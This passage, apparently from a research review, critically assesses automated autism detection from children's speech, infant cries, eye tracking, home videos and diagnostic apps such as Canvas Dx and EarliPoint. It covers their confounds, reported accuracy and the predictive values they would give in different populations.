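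5. It either averages the numbers over all the child's utterances or classifies each utterance separately and combines the results.
6. A classifier converts the numbers to a score, which the makers compare with a threshold.

Mistakes in the second step affect everything after it. Suppose a boy's voice averages 280 vibrations per second and his female examiner's averages 200 (the figures here are invented). If a fifth of the speech labelled "child" is hers, the program will measure his pitch as 264. With a male examiner at 120, it would measure 248. If the program confuses the speakers more often in one group, perhaps because those children speak less clearly, the groups will appear to differ in pitch even if their voices are the same. The separation method in *Prosodic signatures of ASD severity and developmental delay in preschoolers* was designed for sessions with a male adult, and its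 developers wanted it to work better with women before wider use.

Newer systems start from a pretrained speech model, a large network that has already learned general patterns of speech. Researchers then adapt it with a small number of their own recordings. One such model, Whisper, learned from 680,000 hours of speech, according to *Exploring Speech Foundation Models for Speaker Diarization Across Lifespan* (2026). In *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) adapted Whisper to separate the speakers and transcribe their words together. For each utterance, their system writes out the start and end times, the speaker (child or adult) and the words. A second part of the network labels every moment as child, adult or silence, which keeps the system from placing utterances in silent stretches. On two sets of recordings, the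 system made fewer transcription errors than systems that do the two jobs one after the other, where a mistake in the first carries over to the second.

Clinical recordings are still difficult to transcribe and label automatically. *ChildVox* (2026) compared several pretrained models on recordings of ADOS sessions. The best model had a word error rate of 40.2%, which means about 40 wrong, missing or added words for every 100 the speakers said. The same model's rate was 14.8% on a standard collection of children's speech. On the ADOS sessions, its error rate for labelling who was speaking was 42.5%.

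### How much autistic voices differ

An early large attempt used LENA, a small recorder that a child wears all day at home. In 2010, Oller and colleagues analysed such recordings automatically and reported that they could distinguish the sounds of typically developing children from those of autistic children and children with a language delay. A day-long recording contains far more speech than a clinic visit, and no stranger has to ask the child questions, but background noise differs between homes. *Automated measurement* describes how researchers can now use other software to measure pitch and count speech sounds in LENA recordings.

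Most later studies were much smaller and disagreed with one another. Of 17 studies from 2010 to 2016, 13 found a wider pitch range in autistic people and four found a narrower one. Fusaroli and colleagues pooled such results in a 2017 meta-analysis. They later updated it and tested its findings on more than 1,000 recordings, in Danish and American English, from 77 autistic and 72 non-autistic children and adolescents.

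The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. A positive number means a higher value in the autistic group. The two right-hand columns come from an analysis that started by assuming little or no difference.

| Measure | Earlier studies, pooled | Danish | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Pitch variability | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
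| Speech rate | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Number of pauses | 0.40 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Length of pauses | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Autistic speakers had higher pitch and longer pauses in both languages, although the Danish difference in pitch was small enough to be due to chance. A second analysis, which used the earlier studies as its starting point, put the pitch differences at 0.27 and 0.43 and was better at predicting data it had not used. The difference in the number of pauses was the reverse of what the earlier studies had found. Three measures of voice quality, including creak, differed in the same direction in both languages, but by only 0.06 to 0.15. Fusaroli and colleagues concluded that there is probably no single autistic voice. Their sample included only seven autistic girls.

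Even a test based on the pooled pitch differences would be weak. If pitch follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a difference of 0.38 corresponds to an AUC of 0.61 and a difference of 0.48 to an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The differences seem related to autism in particular. *Overlap and Differences of Autism and ADHD* reports that autistic participants had a slightly higher, more variable and breathier voice after adjustment for age, sex and IQ, while participants with ADHD showed none of these differences. The effects were again small, at 0.08 to 0.13. The autistic participants were also slightly louder, but loudness is the measure that depends on the microphone.

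### New children, new tasks and new languages

A classifier can combine dozens of weak differences, so it could in principle do much better than pitch alone. Reported accuracies for some published programs are as high as 96%. Rybner, Jessen and colleagues (2022), in *Vocal markers of autism*, tested whether such results carry over to other recordings. They chose a published method with a reported accuracy of 88% and retrained it on recordings of 74 autistic and 58 non-autistic boys who spoke Danish or American English. The boys had retold stories, and the Danish boys had also described short videos. The researchers removed background noise and the interviewer's voice, kept each boy's recordings together when they split the data, and selected the measurements without using the test data.

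The results are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number; 1 is perfect.

| Test | F1 |
|---|---|
| New boys, same task and language | 0.59 to 0.89 |
| Same boys, different task | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Same kind of task, different language | 0.40 and 0.45 |

The first row covers three classifiers built the same way from three sets of recordings. Their accuracies ranged from 62% to 87%, so a good result on one set is weak evidence of a good result on another. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since the smallest test had only 18 boys.

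The second row is more worrying because these were the same boys, recorded on the same day with the same equipment, and describing a video is similar to retelling a story. The classifiers had probably learned something about how the boys did one particular task. In the other language, the classifiers did worse than guessing. This doesn't prove language was the cause, because the Danish and American boys also came from different studies and differed somewhat in age.

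In *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech*, Kakouros and Myllylä (2026) repeated the language test with Finnish, French and Slovak. The Finnish data came from six autistic and six non-autistic boys, the French from six and three, and the Slovak from 37 and 29 children. No child was in both the training and the test data. The program classified single utterances, so its accuracy should be compared with the share of utterances that came from autistic children.

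| Training and test | Accuracy | Utterances from autistic children |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish only | 84% | 84% |
| French only | 68% | 57% |
| Slovak only | 63% | 56% |
| All three together | 61% | 62% |
| Other two, tested on Finnish | 68% | 84% |
| Other two, tested on Slovak | 56% | 56% |
| Other two, tested on French | 28% | 57% |

The Finnish result, which looks best, is no better than labelling everything as autistic. Kakouros and Myllylä describe the transfer to Slovak as a moderate success because its F1 was 0.70, but labelling every Slovak utterance as autistic would give 0.72. They weren't trying to build the most accurate classifier, and they advise caution about the Finnish figure themselves. Still, their results are weak evidence that a program trained on some languages works in another.

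Many languages may still share some differences between autistic and non-autistic speech. *Autistic people demonstrate speech rhythm differences that are consistent across languages* (Ellwood, 2022) reports on a machine-learning study that found some rhythm differences in both English and Cantonese, while other differences were specific to one language. Average pitch also mattered in all three languages that Kakouros and Myllylä studied. But even an average difference found in every language can be too small to classify an individual child.

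### What else differs between the recordings

In 2013, organisers of a speech-processing competition released recordings for detecting autism. Rybner and colleagues recount that Bone and colleagues found successful programs relied more on background noise and echo than on the children's voices. Such a program would fail if the autistic children were recorded in the other group's room.

The Finnish and French recordings have the same weakness, because the autistic boys and the other boys were in different places. The Finnish autistic boys were in a hospital group for social skills, and the other boys were at a school. The French-speaking autistic boys were in therapy groups in Geneva and Orbe, and the other three were in Lausanne. Testing the program on new boys doesn't help, because a new autistic boy recorded at the same hospital would have the same echo in his recording. The Slovak children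 all did the same task with the same experimenter, which makes the modest 63% the most believable of the three results.

The adult can also affect how the child speaks. Kakouros and Myllylä noticed that the Finnish autistic boys spoke more expressively, possibly because they knew the clinician better. An examiner who knows the diagnosis may also speak more slowly to an autistic child, ask simpler questions or wait longer for an answer. This changes the child's pauses and share of the conversation, even if the program separates the two voices perfectly.

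Age is another problem, because voices become deeper as children grow. If the autistic children in a study are younger on average, a classifier can do well by recognising younger voices. *Acoustic features of emotional expression in 5-year-old children with autism spectrum disorder* (Okuizumi, Terada and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of this problem by comparing 19 autistic and 19 typically developing children who were all five. Children of the same age can still differ in language ability, which affects their speech rate, pauses and vocabulary. *Prosodic signatures* found that voice quality tracked developmental difficulties among autistic preschoolers, so a classifier could be detecting a general delay. A comparison group of only typically developing children can't separate autism from general delay.

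The largest recent study tried to remove some of these cues. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening*, recorded 1,035 people aged 3 to 18 at 27 Chinese sites. Of these, 350 were autistic, 370 were typically developing and 315 had other developmental disorders. Each person played and talked for 5 to 10 minutes. The program used video, sound and 12 statistics about the dialogue, such as the number of turns and the child's share of the talking, but not the words themselves.

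| Input, autistic against typically developing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.593 |
| Dialogue statistics only | 0.701 |
| Video only | 0.948 |
| All together | 0.953 |

The figure for sound is close to the 0.61 implied by the pooled difference in pitch. Who talked, and how much, was more informative than how the voice sounded. These results come from cross-validation with typically developing children as the comparison group, which is the easier test. Even the full system reached only 0.719 when the comparison group was children with other developmental disorders.

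Sound may have been a poor predictor of autism partly because of how Chen and colleagues removed differences between sites. For each site, they subtracted the average of the training recordings and divided by their spread, which removes the effect of the room and microphone. But some sites apparently had only autistic or only typically developing children. If the autistic children at one site have higher voices than the typically developing children at another, subtracting each site's average removes that difference too.

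The study's test on new sites doesn't settle the question either. Chen and colleagues combined several sites into each of six test groups so that every group would contain both autistic children and others. Within a group, the autistic children could still come mostly from one site and the others from another. If the sites with autistic children tend to resemble one another, for instance because they are special schools, a program could use that resemblance even at a site it wasn't trained on.

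Researchers can best rule out such shortcuts by recording both groups in the same rooms, with the same microphones and tasks, and with an adult who doesn't know each child's diagnosis. The groups should be similar in age, sex and language ability, and the comparison group should include children with language delay or ADHD. Researchers can then test the finished classifier at another site that recorded both groups the same way.

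Researchers can also easily check existing recordings by training the same classifier on only the silent stretches, and then on only the adult's speech. If it can still separate the groups from silence, it is probably picking up differences between the recording rooms. If it can separate them from the adult's speech, the adult spoke differently to the two groups. That difference could be a useful sign of how a conversation went, but it isn't a property of the child's voice.

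### Infant cries

Crying would be convenient to measure because babies do it long before they talk. Pusil, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Early Identification of Autism Using Cry Analysis*, reviewed 11 studies with 736 participants. Six of these, with 187 children aged up to 18 months, had the data needed to compare pitch. Four found higher-pitched cries in the autistic or "elevated likelihood" group, and two found lower-pitched ones. The pooled difference was 0.685 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.235 to 1.604, so the data are compatible with a large difference, no difference or a small one in the opposite direction.

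"Elevated likelihood" usually means that an older brother or sister is autistic. Many of these babies will not be autistic themselves, so the comparison is partly about family history. The pooled analysis also seems to give one study too much weight. It counts 39 infants from a 2012 study by Sheinkopf and colleagues, but the test that the review quotes for pitch has ten degrees of freedom, which means about 12 infants. Probably only some of the babies produced the pain cries that the test compared.

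Pusil and colleagues are more positive about machine learning, which they credit with accuracies above 90%. They cite three studies for this:

- The first trained on cries from ten autistic and ten other children and reported a sensitivity of 86% for boys and 71% for girls. These percentages fit 12 of 14 boys and five of seven girls. The children were 18 to 53 months old, so this was hardly a test for infants.
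- The second had 2,187 cries from only 43 toddlers. One classifier was 97.7% accurate and another 79.1%. If cries from the same toddler were in both the training and the test data, the better classifier may simply have recognised the toddlers.
- The third reported no accuracy at all, according to the review's own table.

The third study, *Acoustic Cry Characteristics in Preterm Infants and Developmental and Behavioral Outcomes*, followed 363 babies born early. Features of their cries were associated with a positive autism screen at the age of two, and also with language and cognitive deficits and behaviour problems. *The significance of an infant's cry* describes longer, higher-pitched cries in malnourished babies and unusual cries in babies with neurological disorders. An unusual cry might therefore be a reason to examine a baby, without pointing to autism in particular.

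Four of the review's five authors have ties to Zoundream, a company that analyses infant cries, but they report the non-significant result plainly and call for larger studies. Hedrih (2026), in *Analyzing infant cries to detect autism shows potential*, fairly concluded from the review that definitive evidence is still lacking.

### Speech alongside other measures, and over time

Speech is cheap to record, and clinicians already assess it. The review *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder* recommends using it to complement other signs, not as independent evidence for a diagnosis. How much speech adds depends on what other data is available. In the study by Chen and colleagues, adding sound and dialogue to video raised the AUC by only 0.005, much less than the variation between rounds of cross-validation. Speech could be more useful when there is no video, or when a clinician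 wants to know something specific, such as how often a child starts a conversation.

The argument for using speech to follow one person over time is better. Comparing a girl with her own earlier recordings doesn't require autistic people to sound alike, and it removes many differences unrelated to autism, such as sex, native language and, if the clinic keeps the same equipment, the microphone.

Some measures track how pronounced a child's autistic traits are. Fusaroli and colleagues found that slower speech went with higher ADOS scores in both languages. *Objective measurement of vocalizations in the assessment of autism spectrum disorder* (2022) cites a program that accounted for about 40% of the variation in severity scores among 30 children. Another accounted for 67% among 72 Hebrew-speaking children, although experts had first picked out the children's vocalisations. These studies compared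 different children, so they don't show that a program would detect changes in one child.

In *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models*, Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues (2026) used the Brief Observation of Social Communication Change (BOSCC). In the BOSCC, trained coders watch 12 minutes of play and conversation and rate 20 behaviours by answering a series of linked questions about each. The researchers gave language models the same questions for two of the behaviours: back-and-forth conversation on a topic, and echoed or stereotyped speech. They used 163 recordings of 38 children, only seven of whom were autistic.

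A rating counted as correct only if the model answered every question on the coder's path correctly. For conversation, the best result without worked examples was 33.6%, compared with 14.3% by guessing. Giving one model four worked examples raised its score to 37.9%. For echoed speech, the best result was 26.3%, compared with 16.7% by guessing. Labelling the speakers in the transcript helped in 12 of 14 comparisons. Given only the sound, the one model that could process it did no better than guessing. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is fairly small, so larger ones may do better.

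The language model reported unusual speech other than repetition in 21 of the 28 segments where human coders had found none. In one recording, a child said "A cookie!", the transcription program wrote "I'm cookie", and the model treated this as an odd way of referring to oneself. Such mistakes would matter in a clinic, where a child's score could improve because a later recording was clearer, without any change in how the child talks.

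Children's voices also change as they grow, so a lower pitch after a year of therapy may be due only to age. Before treating a change in the score as progress, a clinic would need to know how much the score varies when the same child is recorded twice in one week, and how it changes with age in children who receive no therapy.

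## How accurate are video, gaze and app tools in clinics?

American doctors can prescribe two products that help them diagnose autism in young children. Canvas Dx combines questionnaires with home videos, and EarliPoint tracks where a child looks while watching films. Researchers have tested both on children who did not yet have a diagnosis, which is harder than telling known autistic children from typically developing ones. In its main trial, Canvas Dx gave a result for only a third of the children, and 88% of those results were correct. EarliPoint gave a result for almost every toddler in its main trial, and 76% of those results were correct.

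### How Canvas Dx works

Canvas Dx belongs to Cognoa, a company that Dennis Wall co-founded, and it grew out of his group's attempts to shorten the ADOS and the ADI-R. It is for children aged 18 to 72 months whose parent or doctor is worried about their development. Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*, describe its three inputs:

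- A parent answers 18 or 21 questions on a phone, depending on the child's age. This takes about five minutes.
- The parent uploads two home videos, each between 90 seconds and five minutes long. A trained analyst watches them and answers 28 or 33 questions about the child's behaviour, which takes about 11 minutes.
- A doctor sees the child, in person or by video call, and answers 13 or 15 questions in about ten minutes.

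Each child therefore ends up with 64 answers about behaviors such as eye contact, pretend play and repetitive movements. The analysts who watch the videos have at least a master's degree and five years of experience with autistic children. The AI only combines their answers with those of the parent and the doctor. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees in which each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones.

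The resulting score is positive for autism above an upper threshold, negative below a lower one, and indeterminate in between. Zadeh had proposed the same arrangement for fuzzy sets. Cognoa and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, agreed that the positive predictive value had to be above 65% and the negative predictive value above 85%. Cognoa then tried thresholds that met these minimums and left different shares of children without a positive or negative result.

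### The main trial of Canvas Dx

The trial enrolled 711 children at 14 sites in six states, and 425 completed it. Another 126 dropped out before all three inputs were collected, and 160 never had the specialist assessment, often because the pandemic had closed the clinic. Several of the researchers, including Wall, had ties to Cognoa.

For the reference diagnosis, a specialist examined each child. A second specialist then independently judged the case from the records and a video of part of the examination. The two disagreed on 21% of the children, and a third specialist decided those cases.

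| Canvas Dx result | Autistic | Another condition | No condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |
| Total | 122 | 263 | 40 | 425 |

Among the 135 children with a definite result, sensitivity was 98.4% (63 of 64) and specificity 78.9% (56 of 71). The positive predictive value was 80.8% and the negative predictive value 98.3%. These are good results for a difficult group, in which nine out of ten children had autism or another developmental or behavioural condition. The 15 false alarms were mostly understandable, since all of these children had another condition and in five cases one of the specialists had thought the child was autistic.

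The sensitivity of 98.4% excludes the 58 autistic children whose result was indeterminate. Of all 122 autistic children, 52% got a positive result and 48% an indeterminate one. Of the 303 children who were not autistic, 18% got a negative result and 77% an indeterminate one. A doctor who used Canvas Dx on 100 children like those in the study could expect about 15 correct positives, 4 false positives, 13 correct negatives and 68 children who still needed an assessment. About one in 400 children tested would be autistic but get a negative result.

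### What an indeterminate result costs

Leaving out the children with middling scores raises accuracy among the rest because the program would misjudge those children most often, though it is hard to say how often. Megerian and colleagues write that without the indeterminate category, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. Those figures assume that the program would misjudge all 290 children with indeterminate results. Tossing a coin for each of them would give an overall sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 57%, so the comparison makes abstaining look more valuable than it was.

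Cognoa's analysis of the first 254 prescriptions in ordinary practice is more useful here, because it tried other thresholds on the same children.

| Thresholds | Definite results | Wrong results | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 55 | 0 | 0% |
| Those in use | 160 | 10 | 6% |
| Less cautious | 205 | 26 | 13% |

In the third row, 45 more children get an answer than in the second, but there are also 16 more mistakes, so more than a third of the extra answers would have been useless or harmful. The perfect score in the first row probably overstates the tool's accuracy, since the company chose those thresholds using the same children's results.

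Because of this caution, two out of three families in the main trial would have filled in the forms, filmed the child and seen the doctor, and still had to join the queue for a specialist. They would also have learned little, because 20% of the children with an indeterminate result were autistic, compared with 29% of everyone in the trial. A doctor who assumed these children were probably not autistic would miss autism in one in five of them.

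Canvas Dx gives no answer when its score is unclear. Megerian and colleagues defend this indeterminate result as a way to pick out complicated cases for specialists, but the trial provides little evidence that these are the children specialists find hardest to diagnose. They report that 91% of the children who got no answer had at least one neurodevelopmental condition, but the figure was 90% among children who did get an answer. Specialists were "completely certain" of the diagnosis for 64% of the autistic children for whom the program abstained and in 71% of the cases it had flagged, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

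### Later studies of Canvas Dx

In 2023 Cognoa adjusted the thresholds so that more children would get a definite result. According to Sollis and colleagues, this did not change the accuracy. The later studies have fewer indeterminate results.

| Study | Children | Autistic | Definite result | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
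| Main trial | 425 | 29% | 32% | 98% | 79% | 81% | 98% |
| First prescriptions | 254 | 55% | 63% | 99% | 82% | 92% | 98% |
| Specialist clinic in Washington | 28 | 68% | 79% | 94% | 80% | 94% | 80% |

The positive predictive value rose from 81% in the trial to 92% in the first prescriptions, mostly because a larger share of the children were autistic. With the new mix of children, the trial's sensitivity and specificity would have given about 91%. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorised products, nevertheless describes the results from the first prescriptions as improved performance.

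The reference diagnosis was also weaker than in the trial. Cognoa had a panel of specialists judge each case from the same questionnaires and videos the device used, without examining the child. If a parent had overlooked something or the videos showed a good day, that would have misled both the program and the panel, and their shared error would have counted as agreement. For 39 of the children with an indeterminate result, Cognoa also had the conclusion of the child's own clinician, who disagreed with the panel in nine cases.

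*Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, a primary care study sponsored by Cognoa, reports on seven clinicians who used Canvas Dx with 80 children. The device gave a definite result for 42 of the children, and all 42 results matched the final diagnosis. But the clinicians saw the result before they made the diagnosis, and they had supplied one of the device's three inputs themselves, so the perfect agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

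That study's main finding was that families waited an average of 39 days from enrolment to an autism diagnosis, while nearby specialist centres had typical waits of 180 days for younger children and 264 for older ones. It is hard to know how much the device contributed to the shorter wait, because the clinicians had all learned to diagnose autism without it, in a training programme called ECHO Autism, and the study had no comparison group of children whom they assessed in their usual way. The clinicians said the device made some of their work easier but did not replace a structured observation in every case. The study excluded children with epilepsy, deafness, blindness and several genetic conditions, in line with the device's labelling.

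The newest report, *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, comes from the specialist clinic in the last row of the table. Here too the specialists knew the result when they made their diagnosis. Only five of the children with a definite result were not autistic, and the program was right about four of them, so the true specificity could be anywhere from 38% to 96%. One clinician said that Canvas Dx had confirmed a clinical impression without necessarily changing the decision, and that it might be more useful to less specialised doctors. All the parents who answered the survey found the app easy to use, and most finished their part in under 15 minutes.

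Indeterminate results now include whether the likelihood of autism is low, moderate or high. In the data Cognoa used to develop these categories, 5% of children in the low category were autistic, 25% in the moderate and 35% in the high. Among the first prescriptions, where autism was more common, the shares were 13%, 33% and 56%. A doctor could reasonably use the categories to decide whom to refer first, but even a low likelihood does not safely rule out autism.

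These figures may soon be out of date. The FDA's 2025 clearance allows Cognoa to retrain the model and change its thresholds under an agreed plan, according to Innolitics, a firm that publishes summaries of FDA decisions.

### EarliPoint

EarliPoint measures how a child watches other people. According to The Transmitter's *Tablet-based tool to spot autism validated in two studies* (2023), the child watches films of other children playing and talking together for 8 to 12 minutes while a camera tracks the eyes. Software analyses the eye movements and, 10 to 15 minutes later, delivers a report on whether the child might be autistic, with estimates of social disability, verbal ability and nonverbal ability. An operator needs only an hour of training. Ami Klin and Warren Jones of the Marcus Autism Center in Atlanta led the research and in 2020 founded EarliTec Diagnostics, which holds the licences.

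Two early studies tested the method on 1,089 children in total. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* reports a sensitivity of 81.9% and a specificity of 89.9% in the first study, and 80.6% and 82.3% in the second.

The main trial, *Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis* (2023), enrolled 499 children aged 16 to 30 months at six specialist centres. Each child had the eye-tracking test and a full expert assessment on the same day, and the test operators and clinicians did not know each other's results. This is a very strong design for a diagnostic study. The test failed to produce a result for only 24 children. Of the other 475, 221 were autistic.

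EarliPoint had a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 80.7%. It flagged 157 of the 221 autistic toddlers, missed the other 64, and wrongly flagged 49 of the 254 who were not autistic. Both predictive values work out at 76%, so about one result in four was wrong, whether positive or negative.

EarliTec and the FDA usually give higher figures, a sensitivity of 78.0% and a specificity of 85.4%, which come from the 335 toddlers whose diagnosis the clinicians were certain about. One argument for excluding the other children is that when clinicians are unsure, a disagreement may not be the test's fault. But those are the children for whom a doctor would most want help. Subtracting the results for the 335 from the totals shows how the test did on the rest.

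| Toddlers in the main trial | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain diagnosis | 335 | 78% | 85% |
| Uncertain diagnosis | 140 | 56% | 68% |
| All with a usable test | 475 | 71% | 81% |

In the uncertain group, EarliPoint's balanced accuracy is only 62%. Some of the diagnoses in that group may have been wrong and EarliPoint may have been right, but nobody can tell without seeing how the children develop. Geraldine Dawson, an autism researcher at Duke University who works on another screening tool, said in Psychiatric News that to show eye tracking makes a diagnosis more certain, researchers would have to follow the children with uncertain diagnoses and check whether the test predicted who later received an autism diagnosis.

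The test's scores had a correlation of −0.75 with the experts' ratings of social disability, which means that children with lower scores usually had more pronounced difficulties. The scores also had a correlation of 0.65 with both verbal and nonverbal ability. These correlations show that the test measures real differences between children, but a test that follows general ability may also flag a child who has a delay but isn't autistic.

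Lonnie Zwaigenbaum, a paediatrician at the University of Alberta who was not involved in the research, told The Transmitter that established instruments do better than EarliPoint. The ADOS module for toddlers has a sensitivity and specificity of 80 to 90%, but it requires a trained examiner, and EarliPoint is much easier to run. *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder* lists poor eye-tracker calibration, uncooperative children, and differences in equipment and surroundings among the factors that affect eye-tracking tests.

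### EarliPoint's new borderline result

In March 2026 the FDA cleared EarliPoint for children up to age seven. The new version can also give a third result, "borderline", similar to Canvas Dx's indeterminate result. The FDA's summary, which Innolitics reproduces, gives a sensitivity of 80.2% and a specificity of 81.3% for both age groups together. The sensitivity looks slightly better than before, but the calculation leaves out the borderline children.

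| Age | Children | Borderline | Share borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 30 months | 335 | 28 | 8% |
| 31 to 95 months | 477 | 108 | 23% |
| Both | 812 | 136 | 17% |

The toddlers in this table are the same 335 with a certain diagnosis, so the effect of the third category is visible. EarliPoint originally flagged 117 of the 150 autistic toddlers in that group, or 78%. The published percentages imply that 12 of the 33 it missed are now borderline. Leaving those 12 out raises sensitivity to 117 of 138, or 85%, although the test flags exactly the same children. The increase doesn't mean that the test has become better at recognising autism. For a family, a borderline result is still better than a wrong "negative", because the doctor then knows to keep looking.

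The combined figures include only 307 of the 499 toddlers who enrolled. The others had no usable test, an uncertain diagnosis or a borderline result.

In the older children, sensitivity was 77.1% and specificity 78.6%, again without the borderline cases. If half of the 108 borderline children were autistic (the actual number may be quite different), only about 61% of all the autistic children in that study would have tested positive. The non-autistic children may also have been easier to tell apart from autistic children than those a clinic sees. Shriver Center's *Measure ASD Research Study*, a recruitment notice for what seems to be the same study (EarliTec sponsored it, and the age range is almost the same), invited typically developing children as well as children with suspected autism.

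It should soon become clearer how well eye tracking works outside company trials. Researchers have submitted a paper on the performance of an FDA-cleared eye-tracking aid at five clinics between August 2023 and November 2025, according to *Real-world performance of an eye-tracking-based diagnostic aid for autism spectrum disorder*, an entry in the catalogue of AUCD, an American association of disability research centres.

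### SenseToKnow and routine check-ups

Canvas Dx and EarliPoint are for children someone is already worried about. SenseToKnow, a tablet app from Duke University, is meant to screen all toddlers. At a routine check-up, a toddler watches short films while the tablet's camera records her, and then pops bubbles on the screen. Software measures where she looks, her facial expressions and head movements, whether she turns when someone calls her name, and how she touches the screen. Boosted decision trees, the same general method Canvas Dx uses, turn these measurements into a score. Apple has licensed technology related to the app, and Duke and several of the developers, including Dawson, have benefited financially.

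In the main study, published in 2023, Perochon and colleagues tested the app on 475 toddlers aged 17 to 36 months at ordinary check-ups. Clinicians diagnosed 49 of them as autistic, and another 98 had a developmental or language delay. The app's reported sensitivity was 87.8% and its specificity 80.8%, with a positive predictive value of 40.6% and a negative predictive value of 97.8%.

These percentages fit only if the comparison group was the 328 toddlers with neither autism nor a delay. In a real clinic, the app would also be used on children with delays, like the 98 in the study, and would surely flag some of them too. The sensitivity may also be too high, because toddlers generally did not get a full assessment if they passed the usual questionnaire and neither their parents nor the doctor had concerns. An autistic child whom everyone overlooked would therefore have counted as not autistic.

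Parents can also use the app at home on their own phone or tablet. In a study of 620 toddlers, 188 of them autistic, the home version had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 93.3%. Its positive predictive value was 84.3%, more than twice as high as at the check-ups, partly because a much larger share of the children were autistic. Princeton Engineering's *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* (2026) reported success with a digital tool in autistic children who also have ADHD.

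### Referred children are not like all toddlers

The three main studies recruited very different children, so their results don't show which tool is best.

| Group | How the children came to take part | Autistic |
|---|---|---|
| EarliPoint trial | Referral to a specialist autism clinic | 47% |
| Canvas Dx trial | A parent or doctor had a developmental concern | 29% |
| SenseToKnow study | Routine check-up | 10% |
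| American eight-year-olds | Whole population | 3% |

Referral affects how easy the children are to classify, as well as how many are autistic. A two-year-old referred to an autism clinic probably has fairly obvious signs, which makes autism easier to recognise. The non-autistic children there often have a language delay or another condition that resembles autism, so they are easier to misjudge than an average toddler. If a doctor used EarliPoint on every toddler in a practice, it would probably miss a larger share of the autistic children and wrongly flag a smaller share of the others. This is only a guess because, as Zwaigenbaum noted in 2023, nobody had yet evaluated EarliPoint as a screening test.

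In the Canvas Dx trial, none of the 40 children without any condition got a false positive. This is encouraging, but with so few children the true rate could still be several per cent. Megerian and colleagues also expect fewer indeterminate results in a group with more typically developing children, though their own counts support this only weakly. Of the 40 children without a condition, 26 (65%) got an indeterminate result, compared with 78% of the children who had a condition other than autism. At the trial's thresholds, then, most typically developing children whose parents were worried would have received no definite result.

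### Imitation and home videos

Newer research tools are at an earlier stage. *How AI could make autism screening more accessible* (Pappas, 2026) describes one of them, CAMI-2DNet, built by engineers at the University of Pennsylvania and researchers at the Kennedy Krieger Institute. A child copies simple body movements from a video, and the program uses an ordinary video recording of the child to measure how accurate the imitation is. It needs no special equipment, and because it measures one specific behaviour, a clinician can understand what a low score means.

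A low score could have causes other than autism, however. A clumsy child may try to copy the movement and fail, and a child with ADHD may stop paying attention halfway through. To be useful in a clinic, the system would have to distinguish autistic children from these children as well as from typically developing ones.

Rasool and Washington (2026) studied how much of the analysis of home videos a program can do alone. They used 100 videos from GuessWhat?, a therapeutic game app, half showing autistic children and half showing neurotypical children. Their program classified the emotion on the child's face in individual frames and gave each classification a confidence score. If the score was below a chosen threshold, or the program could not classify the face, human workers labelled the frame. A second step used these labels to predict whether the child was autistic.

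The AUC was 0.54 with AI labels alone, hardly better than guessing, and 0.76 with human help. At the strictest threshold, people had labelled most of the frames (597 of 1,000). Average sensitivity was 51% at the loosest threshold and 66% at the strictest, but it didn't rise steadily in between. The results also varied a lot between rounds of cross-validation, as expected when each round tests about 20 children. Rasool and Washington say the findings are exploratory and don't isolate the effect of the human labels.

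Even 0.76 is modest for a comparison with neurotypical children. The choice of facial emotion may partly explain this, since it is only a small part of what a clinician looks at. Chen and colleagues' program did far better with video alone, but it used recordings made for the purpose, and home videos are shorter and messier. People seem to handle home videos better than programs do, judging by Tariq and colleagues' results with untrained raters.

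This helps explain why Canvas Dx still relies on human analysts. Megerian and colleagues aim to reduce that reliance in future versions, because each result currently takes a qualified person about 11 minutes.

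## How many flagged children are not autistic?

If a program with typical published accuracy screened every child in an ordinary population, about 85% of the children it flagged would not be autistic. In a clinic where half the children are autistic, that figure would be only 15%. With the M-CHAT, the best-studied toddler questionnaire, about half of the flagged toddlers were autistic in research studies, but only about one in six were in routine care.

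### The calculation

If one in 31 children is autistic, the rate among American eight-year-olds, then about 323 of every 10,000 children are autistic and 9,677 are not. Wang and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 87.0% and specificity of 84.1% for independent datasets. A program with those averages would flag 281 of the autistic children and miss 42. It would also flag 15.9% of the children who are not autistic, or 1,539.

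| | One in 31 autistic | Half autistic |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic, flagged | 281 | 4,350 |
| Autistic, missed | 42 | 650 |
| Not autistic, flagged | 1,539 | 795 |
| Not autistic, not flagged | 8,138 | 4,205 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 85% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.5% | 87% |

As a formula,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

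where prevalence is the share of the group that is autistic.

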